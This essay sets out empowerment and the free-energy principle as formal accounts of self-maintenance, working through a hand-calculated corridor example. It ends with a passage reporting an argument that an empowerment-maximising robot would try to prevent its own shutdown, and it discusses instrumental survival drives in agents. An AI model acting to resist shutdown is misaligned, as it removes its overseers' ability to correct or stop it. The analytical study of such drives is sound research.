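# Empowerment and the free-energy principle as formal accounts of self-maintenance

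## Self-maintenance, empowerment and free energy: the terms defined

Self-maintenance is the activity by which a living thing keeps itself alive. A bacterium rebuilds its proteins and repairs its membrane, a mammal holds its temperature within a few degrees, and either one dies soon after this work stops. Biologists and philosophers have long described this activity in words, and in the last two decades researchers have also tried to describe it, or something close to it, mathematically. *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) introduced empowerment, a measure of how much an agent's actions can affect what the agent later senses. The neuroscientist Karl Friston proposed the free-energy principle, at first for the brain and later for living systems in general. According to this principle, whatever persists behaves as if it minimised the surprise of its sensations.

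Researchers also use both ideas to build artificial agents, and what the formulas capture may affect whether such an agent tries to keep itself running. Judging the formulas requires an account of self-maintenance that is independent of both. The enactive approach, a school in cognitive science and the philosophy of biology, offers one. Its members hold that mind grows out of the same self-sustaining organisation as life.

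### The enactive account

The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela coined "autopoiesis" in the early 1970s for the organisation that, in their view, makes a thing alive. They defined an autopoietic system as a network of processes producing components that, through their interactions, keep regenerating the network (self-production) and mark the system off as a concrete unit in the space where the processes run (self-distinction). A cell meets both conditions. Its metabolism makes the lipids of its membrane, and the membrane holds the reacting molecules close enough together for metabolism to continue.

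A system can organise itself, hold together and last for a very long time without meeting these conditions. A crystal that forms in a saturated solution does all three, but once it has formed, nothing in it goes on producing anything. The definition also specifies a system's organisation but not its structure. Maturana and Varela used "organisation" for the pattern of relations that makes a system one of a certain kind, and "structure" for the actual components and the relations among them at a given moment. An old oak differs from the seedling it once was in almost everything a botanist could measure, yet its organisation as a living thing has stayed the same throughout.

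Varela later extended the idea to networks that need not be chemical, such as nervous systems. A network has operational closure (sometimes called "organisational closure") if every process in it depends on, and enables, other processes in the same network. Closure refers only to this dependence among processes, so a closed network can still exchange a great deal with its surroundings. A cell takes in food, loses heat and picks up viruses, and many of its processes would fail without outside supplies.

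Enactive writers add that the circle must be precarious, meaning that its processes would run down if the rest of the network stopped sustaining them. An enzyme outside its cell, for example, soon degrades and nothing replaces it. The parts of a mechanical clock also depend on one another while it runs, but a gear can last for a century outside the clock.

The philosopher Hans Jonas had already drawn the contrast behind this requirement in *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966). A stone exists without doing anything until something destroys it, whereas an organism exists only by continually exchanging matter with its surroundings. This exchange gives the organism a kind of freedom, because its identity does not depend on any particular atoms, but it is also a need, because the organism dies if it cannot find new matter. For Jonas, an organism's existence is therefore its own achievement, and it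 has something at stake that a stone does not. The distinction depends little on how long something lasts. A mayfly must act to exist and a pebble need not, even if the pebble outlasts ten thousand generations of mayflies.

Di Paolo (2005) noted in *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency* that autopoiesis is all or nothing: at the level of organisation, a system either has it or has lost it. A system could therefore be autopoietic, and robust enough to survive many disturbances, without registering which of them brought it close to death. To fill this gap, Di Paolo added a further property, adaptivity, defined in relation to the viability boundary, the limit of the states in which a system can continue to exist. In at least some circumstances, an adaptive system that is near enough to this boundary can distinguish tendencies that lead towards it from tendencies that lead away. It can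 then regulate its own states and its relation to its surroundings to turn the former into the latter before it crosses the boundary.

Two bacteria in a sugar broth both metabolise, and both are autopoietic. One drifts with the current. The other senses whether the sugar concentration is rising or falling as it swims, and changes direction more often when it falls. While sugar is plentiful, an observer could not tell them apart by their survival. As the sugar thins out, the drifting bacterium continues as before until it starves, whereas the other has been correcting its course all along. Adaptivity thus depends on where a system is heading as well as where it is. Di Paolo argued that things can go better or worse from an organism's own standpoint only if it has this capacity, and that autopoiesis alone does not supply such a standpoint.

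### Empowerment

An agent acts, its action changes the world, and the change reaches the agent's sensors. Klyubin and colleagues treated this path, from actions through the world to a later sensor reading, as a communication channel of the kind that Claude Shannon analysed in 1948, with the agent as both sender and receiver. Their measure rests on a few notions from Shannon's theory, which Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, set out in order. Entropy is the average uncertainty about a variable before anyone observes it:

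$$H(S) = -\sum_s p(s)\,\log_2 p(s).$$

The toss of a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. The conditional entropy $H(S\mid A)$ is the uncertainty about $S$ that remains for someone who knows $A$. Mutual information is the difference, the amount that knowledge of $A$ removes:

$$I(A;S) = H(S) - H(S\mid A).$$

Let $A$ be the position of a light switch and $S$ the state of the lamp. If someone sets the switch at random and the lamp always follows, the switch carries 1 bit about the lamp. If the lamp flickers at random whatever the switch does, both entropies are 1 bit and the mutual information is zero. But it is also zero if the wiring is perfect and nobody ever touches the switch, because then the lamp never varies. That zero comes from the user's habits and has nothing to do with how much control the switch gives. To remove the effect of habits, one takes the largest value that any way of choosing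 the actions could produce. Shannon called this the channel capacity, and empowerment is the channel capacity from actions to later sensor states:

$$\mathfrak{E}_n = \max_{p(a^n)} I(A^n;\,S_{t+n}).$$

Here $A^n$ is a sequence of $n$ actions starting at time $t$, $S_{t+n}$ is the sensor reading after the last of them, and the maximum is over all probability distributions $p(a^n)$ on the sequences. The number $n$ is the horizon.

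In a deterministic world the formula becomes a matter of counting. Each sequence of actions leads to exactly one sensor reading, so nothing remains uncertain for someone who knows the actions. Then $H(S_{t+n}\mid A^n)=0$, and the mutual information reduces to $H(S_{t+n})$. The entropy of a variable with $K$ possible values is largest when all $K$ are equally likely, and it then equals $\log_2 K$. An agent that can bring about $K$ different readings can always make them equally likely, by picking one action sequence for each reading and choosing among those sequences at random. Hence

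$$\mathfrak{E}_n = \log_2 K,$$

where $K$ is the number of distinguishable outcomes within reach.

Klyubin and colleagues calculated empowerment for an agent on an infinite square grid that can step to any of the four neighbouring cells or stay put, and that senses its own position. After $n$ steps it can be in any of $2n^2+2n+1$ cells, so its empowerment is about 2.3 bits for one step (5 cells) and 5.93 bits for five steps (61 cells). They then added a box that the agent could push. When the agent could also sense the box's position, its five-step empowerment rose to as much as 7.79 bits near the box, because it could end in the same cell with the box in different places. Without a sensor for the box, its empowerment stayed at 5.93 bits everywhere. Effects that the agent cannot sense do not add to its empowerment, which is why the word "distinguishable" belongs in the definition.

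Noise lowers empowerment. If a lamp ends up in the wrong state 11 of every 100 times its switch is used, the capacity is only about half a bit, even though both outcomes are still possible. If ten thousand actions all lead to the same perceived result, empowerment is zero. Empowerment therefore measures how reliably an agent can influence what it perceives, and an agent in a turbulent world may have very little of it.

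Empowerment measures what an agent could do, not what it does. Salge and colleagues point out that an agent seeking empowerment need not behave according to the distribution of actions that achieves the maximum, since it works out how it could affect the world without carrying the possibilities out. To get behaviour from the measure, one computes it separately for each state $w$ of the world, as $\mathfrak{E}_n(w)$. *Why collective behaviours self-organize to criticality* (Chen and Prokopenko, 2025) describes the usual rule, in which the agent averages the empowerment of the states each available action may lead to and can then take the action with the highest average. An agent with perfect knowledge can use the true state $w$, but any other agent has to rely on its sensors and its model of the world, and its estimate may be wrong.

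The horizon strongly affects empowerment values. In a maze of ten by ten cells, Klyubin and colleagues found one-step values between 1 bit, in a dead end where the agent can only stay or leave, and 2.32 bits in the open. With a horizon of ten steps, the values ranged from 4.50 to 6.41 bits and were highest roughly where the average distance to all other cells was shortest. A longer horizon takes more of the maze into account, but dangers and opportunities beyond it still have no effect on the value.

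### The hypothesis that organisms keep their options open

Klyubin and colleagues proposed empowerment to address a problem about evolution. Selection gives sparse feedback, often only whether an organism lives or dies, and an organism cannot learn from its own death. Homeostasis, the regulation of variables such as blood sugar, guides an organism within its lifetime, but the variables and the ways of regulating them differ between species. Klyubin and colleagues conjectured that there is also a general guide, which has the same form for every body and which an organism can evaluate from its immediate situation. They summarized it as "everything else being equal, keep your options open."

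Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, supported the conjecture with examples from very different forms of life. With more sugar around it, a bacterium lives longer and can still swim to more places. Higher rank gives a chimpanzee more choice of mates, and money lets a person do more things. In each case, a quantity that looks specific to the species can be read as a count of options. They suggested that a general drive of this sort might guide organisms before specialised drives exist, and that evolution might then turn its useful parts into specialised drives.

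A later survey, *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013), states the claim more exactly. Its behavioural hypothesis is that evolution has produced organisms that, in the absence of specific goals, behave as if they were maximising their empowerment. This is weaker than the claim that organisms actually compute their empowerment, which the survey does not make for living things. A Pacific salmon that swims upstream, spawns and dies gives up every option it has, but it is not a counterexample, because it acts under a powerful drive to reproduce and the hypothesis covers only behaviour in the absence of specific goals.

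The same clause makes the hypothesis hard to test, because a defender can attribute almost any apparent counterexample to some specific goal. Salge and colleagues concede that existing work does not settle the matter and that the general hypothesis may need to be applied to a particular situation before it can be tested experimentally. Simulated agents that maximise empowerment often behave sensibly, which shows that such a drive could benefit an organism, but testing whether organisms have one requires predictions about how real animals behave.

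Even if the hypothesis is true, empowerment need not always keep an agent alive. Salge and colleagues, in the 2014 paper, distinguish the proximate cause of a behaviour, such as curiosity, from its ultimate cause, the contribution to fitness that led evolution to favour curiosity. Evolution can favour a drive because it helps on average, even if it reliably leads an animal into harm in some circumstances.

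In 2005, Klyubin and colleagues proposed the modelling convention that all of a dead agent's actions have the same effect, so its empowerment is zero. Salge and colleagues later called vanishing empowerment equivalent to death and concluded that maximising empowerment provides a natural aversion to dying. Death does imply zero empowerment under the 2005 convention. But it is doubtful that zero empowerment implies death, since a living animal under full anaesthesia also has no influence that it can perceive.

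### Surprisal and variational free energy

Empowerment contains no description of a good or normal condition. The free-energy approach starts from one, in the form of a probability distribution. The surprisal of a sensation $s$ under a model $p$ is

$$-\log p(s),$$

which is small for sensations that the model makes probable and grows without limit as they become improbable. With logarithms to base 2, a sensation of probability one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one of probability one in a thousand has about 10. The word denotes a number and implies no feeling of astonishment. It does not denote harm either. Odourless carbon monoxide can kill a sleeper without producing a single improbable sensation.

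To find the surprisal of a sensation, one has to add up the probabilities of all the hidden causes that might have produced it, and this is often impossible. De Vries (2026), in *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents*, gives the example of a model with 80 parameters of ten possible values each, for which the sum has $10^{80}$ terms. Variational free energy is a substitute that an agent can compute. Let $x$ stand for the hidden causes, let $p(s,x)$ be the model's joint probability of sensation and cause, and let $q(x)$ be any provisional belief about the cause. Then

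$$F[q] = \sum_x q(x)\,\log\frac{q(x)}{p(s,x)} = -\log p(s) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[q(x)\,\|\,p(x\mid s)\big].$$

The last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. Here it compares the provisional belief with the belief an ideal reasoner would form from the sensation. It is never negative, so free energy is never less than surprisal, and it is zero when the two beliefs match, which makes free energy equal to surprisal.

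An agent can lower its free energy by revising its beliefs or by acting. Suppose a lizard's model contains two places, sun and shade, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. The lizard feels either warm or cold, and nine times in ten it feels warm in the sun and cold in the shade. It now senses cold, which has a probability of 0.18 under the model and therefore a surprisal of 2.47 bits. If the lizard keeps its initial belief that it is in the sun with probability 0.9, its free energy is 3.00 bits. If it revises that belief to even odds, as the model implies it should, its free energy drops to 2.47 bits, the minimum for that sensation. The lizard can also move. Once it senses warmth, which has a probability of 0.82, the surprisal is only 0.29 bits, and with a suitable belief its free energy is equally low.

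Perception closes the gap between free energy and surprisal, and action lowers the surprisal itself. What the lizard seeks depends on which condition its model gives the probability of 0.9. If that condition were the shade, the lizard would seek the cold to lower its surprisal, even if the cold were fatal. Lowering free energy protects a system only when its model assigns high probability to conditions in which the system can live.

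Chen and Prokopenko stress that variational free energy is an informational quantity and does not correspond to thermodynamic free energy, which limits how much work a system can do. A starving animal is short of thermodynamic free energy, but the formula for $F$ does not include how much food the animal has left unless the model includes food among the causes or the sensations.

### Steady states, Markov blankets and the free-energy principle

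The lizard came with a ready-made model. The free-energy principle is meant for any persisting system, including ones that nobody has equipped with a model, so the probabilities have to come from somewhere else. They come from the long-run statistics of the system itself. De Vries starts from a general equation for a system together with its surroundings,

$$\dot z = f(z) + \omega,$$

in which $z$ lists all the variables, $f$ is the regular part of their motion and $\omega$ is random noise. Such a system is in a steady state when the probability of finding it in each of its states no longer changes:

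$$\frac{\partial p(z,t)}{\partial t} = 0.$$

A system in a steady state still changes. A healthy body warms and cools, but the share of time it spends at each temperature may stay much the same from year to year. Physicists call this a non-equilibrium steady state when a continuing flow of energy maintains the pattern, as in a candle flame.

The other ingredient is a division between the system and everything else. One sorts the variables into external states $x$, internal states $m$, sensory states $s$ and active states $a$. The sensory and active states together form a Markov blanket if

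$$p(x,m\mid s,a) = p(x\mid s,a)\;p(m\mid s,a).$$

Once the blanket states are known, knowing the outside states adds no information about the inside states, and vice versa. The inside and outside still influence each other through the blanket. The definition requires only this statistical independence, not a membrane or any process that would build one. A cell membrane may serve as the blanket in some model of a cell, but this has to be argued for the cell in question.

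According to the free-energy principle, if a system has a steady state and a Markov blanket, and some further assumptions hold, its internal and active states tend on average towards the configurations that are most probable under the steady state. High probability means low surprisal, so the system moves as if it were minimising surprisal. Describing this as inference requires interpreting the internal states as encoding a belief $q(x)$ about the outside. The equations of motion are complete without this interpretation. De Vries acknowledges that the dynamics do not force it and that beliefs can be assigned to internal states in more than one way.

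Statisticians call $p(s)$ the evidence that an observation lends to a model, so low surprisal also means high evidence for the model. A system that acts to keep its sensations probable therefore gathers evidence for the model it embodies. If that model describes the conditions of the system's existence, the system gathers evidence that it exists. The philosopher Jakob Hohwy calls this self-evidencing. The definitions so far include nothing that would run down if the activity stopped, so self-evidencing differs from Jonas's idea, although the two sound close.

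### Active inference

Active inference is a design for agents. An engineer who follows it writes down a model of how hidden states produce sensations and how actions change the hidden states, and the agent then perceives and acts by minimising free energy under that model. Because the consequences of an action lie in the future, where there are no sensations yet, the agent scores its plans by their expected free energy. For a plan $\pi$, in the form de Vries uses,

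$$G(\pi) = \underbrace{D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[q(x\mid\pi)\,\|\,\hat p(x)\big]}_{\text{risk}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q(x\mid\pi)}\big[H(s\mid x)\big]}_{\text{ambiguity}}.$$

The distribution $q(x\mid\pi)$ is what the agent predicts will happen if it follows the plan. The distribution $\hat p(x)$ represents its prior preferences, which are the outcomes it treats as expected. De Vries defines these preferences over future states, and other writers define them over future observations. Risk measures how far the predicted outcomes lie from the preferred ones. Ambiguity measures how uninformative the agent's sensations would be in the states to which the plan leads. The agent is more likely to choose a plan with a lower $G$. If we leave out two other terms in de Vries's formula, for habit and for departures from what the agent has learned, the probability of choosing a plan is proportional to $e^{-G(\pi)}$.

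Prior preferences are an unusual way to specify a goal, because an agent minimizes risk by matching its predictions to them, not by making the preferred outcome certain. Suppose the lizard's preferences are 0.9 for sun and 0.1 for shade. A plan that leaves it in the sun with probability one half has a risk of 0.74 bits. A plan that puts it in the sun with certainty has a risk of 0.15 bits, and a plan that leads to the sun nine times in ten has a risk of zero. A designer who wants an agent to avoid an outcome almost regardless of what else it gives up has to set the preference for that outcome close to zero. Ambiguity makes no difference in this example, because the lizard's sensations are equally reliable in both places. If they were no better than a coin toss in the shade, plans that led there would also score worse on ambiguity, and the agent would keep to places where its sensations were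 reliable.

The free-energy principle and active inference are easily confused because they share a vocabulary and most of their authors. The principle is a conditional claim that any physical system satisfying certain assumptions can be described in a certain way. Active inference is a method for building agents, which may succeed or fail. The two also use probabilities differently. In the principle, $p$ summarises where a system actually spends its time. In an active inference agent, the probabilities express preferences that a designer or a learning process has set, and these can favour any states, including ones in which the agent would break down. If an active inference robot performs badly, that is evidence against its model or its preferences, not against the principle. An engineer can also use active inference to build planners without taking a view on whether flames and cells minimise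 free energy.

Preferences are also the main formal difference between free-energy minimisation and empowerment. Chen and Prokopenko class empowerment as purely intrinsic, because it depends only on the agent's own loop of action and sensation, and they describe free-energy minimisation as combining intrinsic and extrinsic utility. A modeller can include survival as a goal in an active inference agent's preferences, whereas the formula for empowerment has no term for such a goal.

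### Three ways in which an agent may come to preserve itself

A self-preservation drive is a disposition to act so as to keep existing or operating. Agents can acquire it in quite different ways, even when the resulting behaviour looks the same.

A designer can write survival into an agent's goal. For example, an active inference robot whose prior preferences favour a charged battery and a moderate temperature protects itself because its objective rewards those states. Evolution can achieve something similar through a stand-in for survival, such as pain. In their 2013 survey, Salge and colleagues give the example of an animal that pulls away from a fire because the burn hurts, without working out its risk of death.

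An agent may also preserve itself because survival serves some other goal. A delivery robot with no preference about its own existence will still recharge if it plans far enough ahead, because it cannot deliver anything with a flat battery. Writers on AI safety call this kind of drive to survive instrumental. The death aversion that Salge and colleagues attribute to empowerment is also instrumental, because the objective rewards influence and an agent must keep operating to have any. An instrumental drive protects the agent only when survival serves the goal. If the robot could deliver its last parcel by driving off a ledge, and had no later deliveries to make, nothing in its objective would stop it from doing so.

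Finally, an observer may describe whatever persists as self-preserving, and the free-energy principle allows this for any system that meets its assumptions. The description can be accurate and useful, but it adds no new cause to the system, and it applies even to things that have no goals in the ordinary sense. The empowerment hypothesis makes a bolder "as if" claim, because it concerns how organisms behave, and their behaviour might have been different.

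One can tell these cases apart by intervening. If someone deletes the preference for a charged battery and the robot stops recharging, survival was written into its goal. If the delivery robot stops recharging once it has no more deliveries to make, the drive was instrumental. Where persistence is only an observer's description, there is no goal to delete, but one can still push the system towards its viability boundary and see whether it acts to avoid crossing it, as Di Paolo's concept of adaptivity suggests.

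Enactivists trace an organism's drive to survive to its precariousness, meaning that its own processes fail unless it keeps them going. Such an organism does not fit well under any of these headings, because no designer gave it survival as a goal, it does not live for the sake of some further task, and its metabolism runs whether or not anyone describes it. The robot with a preference for a charged battery plainly has a goal of survival, but its motors and circuits would stay intact for years if it were left switched off.

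## A corridor with one lethal square, worked under both objectives

The two objectives are easiest to compare in a world small enough to calculate by hand. This corridor is an original example. Squares 0 to 4 lie in a row, and at each step the agent can go left, stay, or go right. A wall stands beyond square 4, so going right from there leaves the agent where it is. Square 0 is lethal, and no action moves the agent off it. The agent always senses which square it is on.

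### Counting outcomes

Nothing in the corridor is random, so two-step empowerment is the logarithm of the number of squares on which the agent could find itself after exactly two steps. There are nine sequences of two actions. From square 1, the three that begin with left end on square 0, and so does staying and then going left. Staying twice, or going right and then left, ends on square 1. Going right once and staying once, in either order, ends on square 2, and going right twice ends on square 3. That makes four distinct outcomes, or 2 bits. The same count for every square gives:

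| Starting square | Squares possible after two steps | Number | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 5 | 2.32 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 2, 3, 4 | 3 | 1.58 |

An agent that always moves towards higher empowerment goes to square 2 from any living square, stays there, and lives for ever. This behaviour is typical of empowerment maximisers, which *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* (2022) describes as moving to the most empowered state they can reach and staying there with high probability. Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, prove that such states lie in the middle of the range of futures an agent can bring about.

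The agent survives, but it doesn't rank the squares by safety. It rates square 1, which is one step from death, above the corner, which is four steps away. Square 1's fourth outcome is death in square 0. The agent can reliably bring this outcome about, and it is distinct from the others, so the formula counts it as an option like any other.

The same thing happens in a published example. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) calculates empowerment for a world with three states and two actions, in which the agent can never leave one of the states. This dead end has zero empowerment at every horizon. Another state has exactly 1 bit at every horizon from one step to five, although most of the longer action sequences from it finish in the dead end. Because empowerment is maximised over the action distribution, its value here depends only on the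 agent being able to choose between two distinct results, however many sequences lead to the dead end.

One could argue that death should not count as a sensor reading, because a dead agent senses nothing. If we leave out every sequence that ends on square 0, squares 2 and 3 tie at 2 bits, and square 1 ties with the corner at 1.58 bits. The agent no longer prefers square 1 to the corner, but it is still indifferent between them, even though the corner is farther from the lethal square.

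Ji and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of empowerment. Potential empowerment is the quantity calculated above, and effective empowerment is the control that a particular way of behaving actually exerts. In their example, a hiker who maximises potential empowerment climbs to the peak, from which many trails lead down, whereas one who maximises effective empowerment walks down the trails. The difference matters in the corridor because an agent on square 2 that transmitted the full 2.32 bits would have to use all five outcomes equally often, and so would die one time in five. According to Ji and colleagues, most methods that scale to complicated environments maximise effective empowerment, so the corridor agent's survival does not automatically carry over to them.

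### A slippery floor

If the agent never slips, it loses nothing by waiting on square 2. Suppose instead that at every step it has a one in a hundred chance of sliding one square to the left, whatever action it chose. An action sequence then no longer determines the outcome, so empowerment has to be calculated as the full channel capacity. Salge and colleagues point out that most existing work assumes that the agent fixes its sequence in advance and does not react to what it senses. Under that assumption, two-step empowerment is about 1.90 bits on square 1, 2.23 on square 2, 1.92 on square 3 and 1.53 in the corner.

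Slips lower all the values and break the tie between squares 1 and 3, but square 2 still has the highest value and square 1 stays well above the corner. This holds for any small enough chance of slipping, because capacity changes smoothly with the probabilities.

The agent therefore waits on a square two slips from death. After one slip it steps back to the right, and a second slip during that step kills it. It survives 10,100 steps on average. An agent that maximised only its survival time would wait in the corner, four slips from death, and would last about 99 million steps on average. The empowerment maximiser avoids death in that it never walks onto square 0 and always retreats from square 1, but it gives up almost all of its life expectancy to have five squares within reach instead of the corner's three.

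Another result of Ji and colleagues helps explain this. They prove that in a world with finitely many states, high potential empowerment guarantees some ability to adapt to a reward the agent does not yet know, provided that the reward is equally likely to point in any direction. If some directions are more likely than others, a highly empowered state may allow no adaptation at all. Survival is such a case, because square 0 is bad for almost any later task. Square 2 is a good place for an agent to wait if it may be told to go anywhere, including square 0.

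### The horizon and the length of a stop

So far the agent has looked two steps ahead. Without slips, other horizons give the following values in bits:

| Horizon | Square 0 | Square 1 | Square 2 | Square 3 | Square 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 0 | 1.58 | 1.58 | 1.58 | 1 |
| 2 steps | 0 | 2 | 2.32 | 2 | 1.58 |
| 3 steps | 0 | 2.32 | 2.32 | 2.32 | 2 |
| 4 steps | 0 | 2.32 | 2.32 | 2.32 | 2.32 |

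With a four-step horizon, the agent can reach any square in the corridor from any living square, so all the living squares tie. It still avoids square 0, but it has no preference among the living squares and may wander onto the one next to square 0.

The slippery floor breaks this tie in favour of the corner, which now has about 2.26 bits against 2.21 on square 2. In the corner the agent can push against the wall, and a further push to the right corrects an earlier slip, so it can reach its targets more reliably. With a four-step horizon, the empowerment maximiser therefore waits on the same square as the pure survivor. It still chooses that square for the control it gives, and the match depends on where the wall is.

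No fixed horizon is long enough for every world. In a dry corridor of a hundred squares, an agent with a four-step horizon is indifferent between square 4 and square 50, because it has nine outcomes from either. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) objects more generally that empowerment misses important non-local information about an agent's control over its environment.

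Looking further ahead also takes more computation. In *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026) put an agent in a five-by-five grid with food in two opposite corners. The agent loses a unit of energy at each step and can never move again once it has none left. With five actions, there are 3,125 possible five-step sequences and nearly ten million ten-step sequences. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote looked only five steps ahead, although the food sources are eight steps apart, and their empowerment agent stayed near one source without evaluating the other.

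The horizon also determines what counts as death. Suppose square 0 holds the agent for one step and then puts it back on square 2. From square 0, the first of two actions now has no effect, and the second takes the agent to square 1, 2 or 3. Square 0 therefore has 1.58 bits, the same as the corner. The other squares keep their values, so a two-step agent still heads for square 2, but it avoids square 0 only as much as it avoids the corner. At four steps, square 0 has 2.32 bits, the same as every other square, and the agent has no reason to avoid it.

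If square 0 holds the agent for two steps before releasing it, the agent's two-step empowerment there is again zero, the same value as if the square had killed it. Whether a switched-off robot has zero empowerment therefore depends on how long it stays off compared with how far ahead empowerment is calculated.

Being able to trigger an interruption can even raise an agent's empowerment. Jung and colleagues also studied a simulated taxi on a five-by-five grid, where delivering a passenger ends the episode and puts the taxi back in the centre. When the taxi has a passenger on board, its three-step empowerment rises at and near the destination, because ending the episode gives it another way to affect where it will be.

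### The same corridor with prior preferences

An active inference agent in the corridor needs something that the empowerment agent did not, a distribution of prior preferences over the squares. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (2025) notes that a designer generally has to specify it in advance, although some agents learn what to expect from their own history. Let the preferences be 0.01 for square 0 and 0.2475 for each of the others. The agent senses its position exactly, so ambiguity is zero and only risk remains. On a dry floor each plan leads to one square with certainty, and the risk is then simply the negative logarithm of that square's preference. In natural units, or nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits), the cost of ending on square 0 is

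$$-\ln 0.01 \approx 4.61,$$

and the cost of ending on any other square is

$$-\ln 0.2475 \approx 1.40.$$

Death is now the worst outcome, and the agent is indifferent among the non-lethal squares. Unlike the two-step empowerment maximiser, it does not value square 1 more highly for being close to the lethal square.

How well this protects the agent depends on how it uses $G$ to choose between plans. Under the rule given earlier, the probability of a plan is proportional to $e^{-G}$, so an agent on square 1 that plans one step ahead moves onto square 0 about 2 per cent of the time. Because it moves at random among the non-lethal squares, it keeps returning to square 1 and dies after fewer than 300 steps on average.

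Designers can prevent this by multiplying $G$ by a number greater than one, often called the precision or inverse temperature, before applying the rule. With a multiplier of 10, the chance of the fatal step falls below one in a hundred trillion. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote found a similar but milder effect in their grid, where the active inference agent's average life rose from 539 steps at a multiplier of 0.5 to 4,883 at 10. At 10, the agent hardly ever left a single food source.

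Risk is also lower when a plan's chance of death matches the probability that the preferences give to square 0. On the slippery floor, staying on square 1 matches it exactly, at one in a hundred. The risk of staying is 1.37 nats, slightly less than the 1.40 for reaching a living square with certainty. An agent that plans one step ahead therefore has no reason to avoid staying there, even though repeating the gamble at every step would probably kill it within a few hundred steps.

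An agent that plans further ahead must also be penalised for remaining dead. If the penalties stopped at death, an agent on square 1 could incur 4.61 nats once and nothing afterwards, whereas four steps of staying alive would add up to 5.59, so it would prefer to die. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote avoid this by penalising death at every later step, with each step counting for 1 per cent less than the one before. A preference of one in a million for death then gives a total penalty of about 1,382 nats. When they set the total to zero, the agent rated being nearly starved above being full at all but the higher multipliers. They chose 100 for their main experiments, because at 1,382 the agent lived much longer but did little besides stay alive. Even when everyone agrees that death is bad, the agent's behaviour depends on how large a penalty the modeller chooses.

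Suppose the preferences were reversed, with 0.96 for square 0 and 0.01 for each of the others. Ending on square 0 would then have a surprisal of 0.04 nats, and ending anywhere else 4.61. With the corridor and equations unchanged, the agent would walk into square 0 as soon as its plans were long enough to reach it. It would be making no mistake, because it treats ending there as the expected outcome.

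An agent without preferences falls between these cases. It assigns every square a probability of 0.2, which gives each a surprisal of 1.61 nats. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (2020) shows that, in a fully observed world, minimising expected free energy without preferences amounts to maximising the entropy of future states. Every plan in the dry corridor has a certain outcome, so all plans have zero entropy and the agent has no reason to choose one that keeps it alive over one that kills it.

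### Where each objective keeps its aversion to death

In active inference, the corridor agent's aversion to death is encoded in its prior preferences, so a designer can strengthen, remove or reverse it by changing that one distribution. Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, similarly says that the survival instinct of active inference agents in general is encoded in the high free energy of departures from preferred conditions.

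Under empowerment, the agent avoids square 0 because its actions there have no effect within its horizon. Because the formula has no term for survival, a designer who wants to remove the aversion has to change the corridor, so that square 0 stops the agent only briefly, or change how far ahead the agent looks.

Kiefer objects to models in which death is a state where everything stands still, because a real organism falls apart when it dies and its disorder increases. Kiefer is criticising a different proposal, that agents maximise the variety of their future actions and states, which could make a disorderly death attractive. Empowerment at square 0 would still be zero if the square scattered the agent's remains at random, because the agent's actions would make no difference to the result.

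Kiefer also reports a claim from the active inference literature that empowerment is the special case of active inference in which all plans are equally risky. The claim concerns a version of free energy that also rewards keeping many plans open. In the corridor, equal preferences make all plans equally risky, but plain expected free energy leaves the agent indifferent among all five squares, whereas two-step empowerment sends it to square 2.

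The contrast comes from the agents' objectives, not from how they reason about the world. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (Biehl, Guckelsberger and colleagues, 2018) separates active inference into the inference that predicts the consequences of actions, the objective that scores those consequences, and the rule that selects an action from the scores. It shows that the same inference and selection rule work with either expected free energy or empowerment as the objective. Two corridor agents could therefore hold identical beliefs about where every action leads, and one could walk into square 0 while the other waited on square 2.

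Biehl and colleagues class the preference term of expected free energy as extrinsic value and mostly set it aside, but they note that one could add it to any of the other objectives they discuss. With such a term, an empowerment maximiser could assign a low value to square 0 itself, even when the stop there is short. The designer would then have to choose how low, as for the active inference agent.

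## A robot that can be switched off: the argument from empowerment to self-preservation

The agent in the corridor could only stay away from the lethal square, which was fixed in place, but a robot may be able to interfere with the person who decides whether to press its off switch. Guckelsberger and Salge (2016) argued in *Does Empowerment Maximisation Allow for Enactive Artificial Agents?* that empowerment can give artificial agents what the enactive tradition demands of them. As part of this argument, they concluded that a robot that maintains its empowerment would try to stop anyone from shutting it down.

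### What an enactive machine would have to do

The demands come from Froese and Ziemke's *Enactive artificial intelligence* (2009). By then, roboticists had largely moved from programs that manipulate symbols to robots that sense and act with a body. Froese and Ziemke welcomed the change but thought that events still mattered to the designer and not to the robot, because the robot's goals came from outside, for example from a value system that the designer had added.

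In one thought experiment, a robot drives around on a table and has to keep moving without falling off the edge. If the experimenter adds a rule that it must also stay on one side of the table, crossing the middle counts as a failure for the experimenter but makes no difference to the robot.

Froese and Ziemke proposed two design principles for enactive artificial agents. First, the agent must be able to generate its own identity as a system at some level of description, which amounts to operational closure under precarious conditions. Second, it must be able to regulate its interaction with its surroundings in relation to a viability constraint. This second principle restates Di Paolo's concept of adaptivity as a design requirement.

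Froese and Ziemke call the demand for a self-generated identity the hard problem of enactive AI, because it seems to rule out the usual ways of making robots. An engineer who assembles a robot decides in advance what the robot is, and so does one who evolves robots in a simulation, because an evolutionary algorithm needs individuals to select from. The remaining option is to design an environment in which an agent could form by itself.

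They also use the off switch to show how far ordinary robots fall short of this demand. A robot is the same system on or off, whereas a living thing is no longer alive once its operations stop. Guckelsberger and Salge start from the opposite view of the switch.

### From zero empowerment to operational closure

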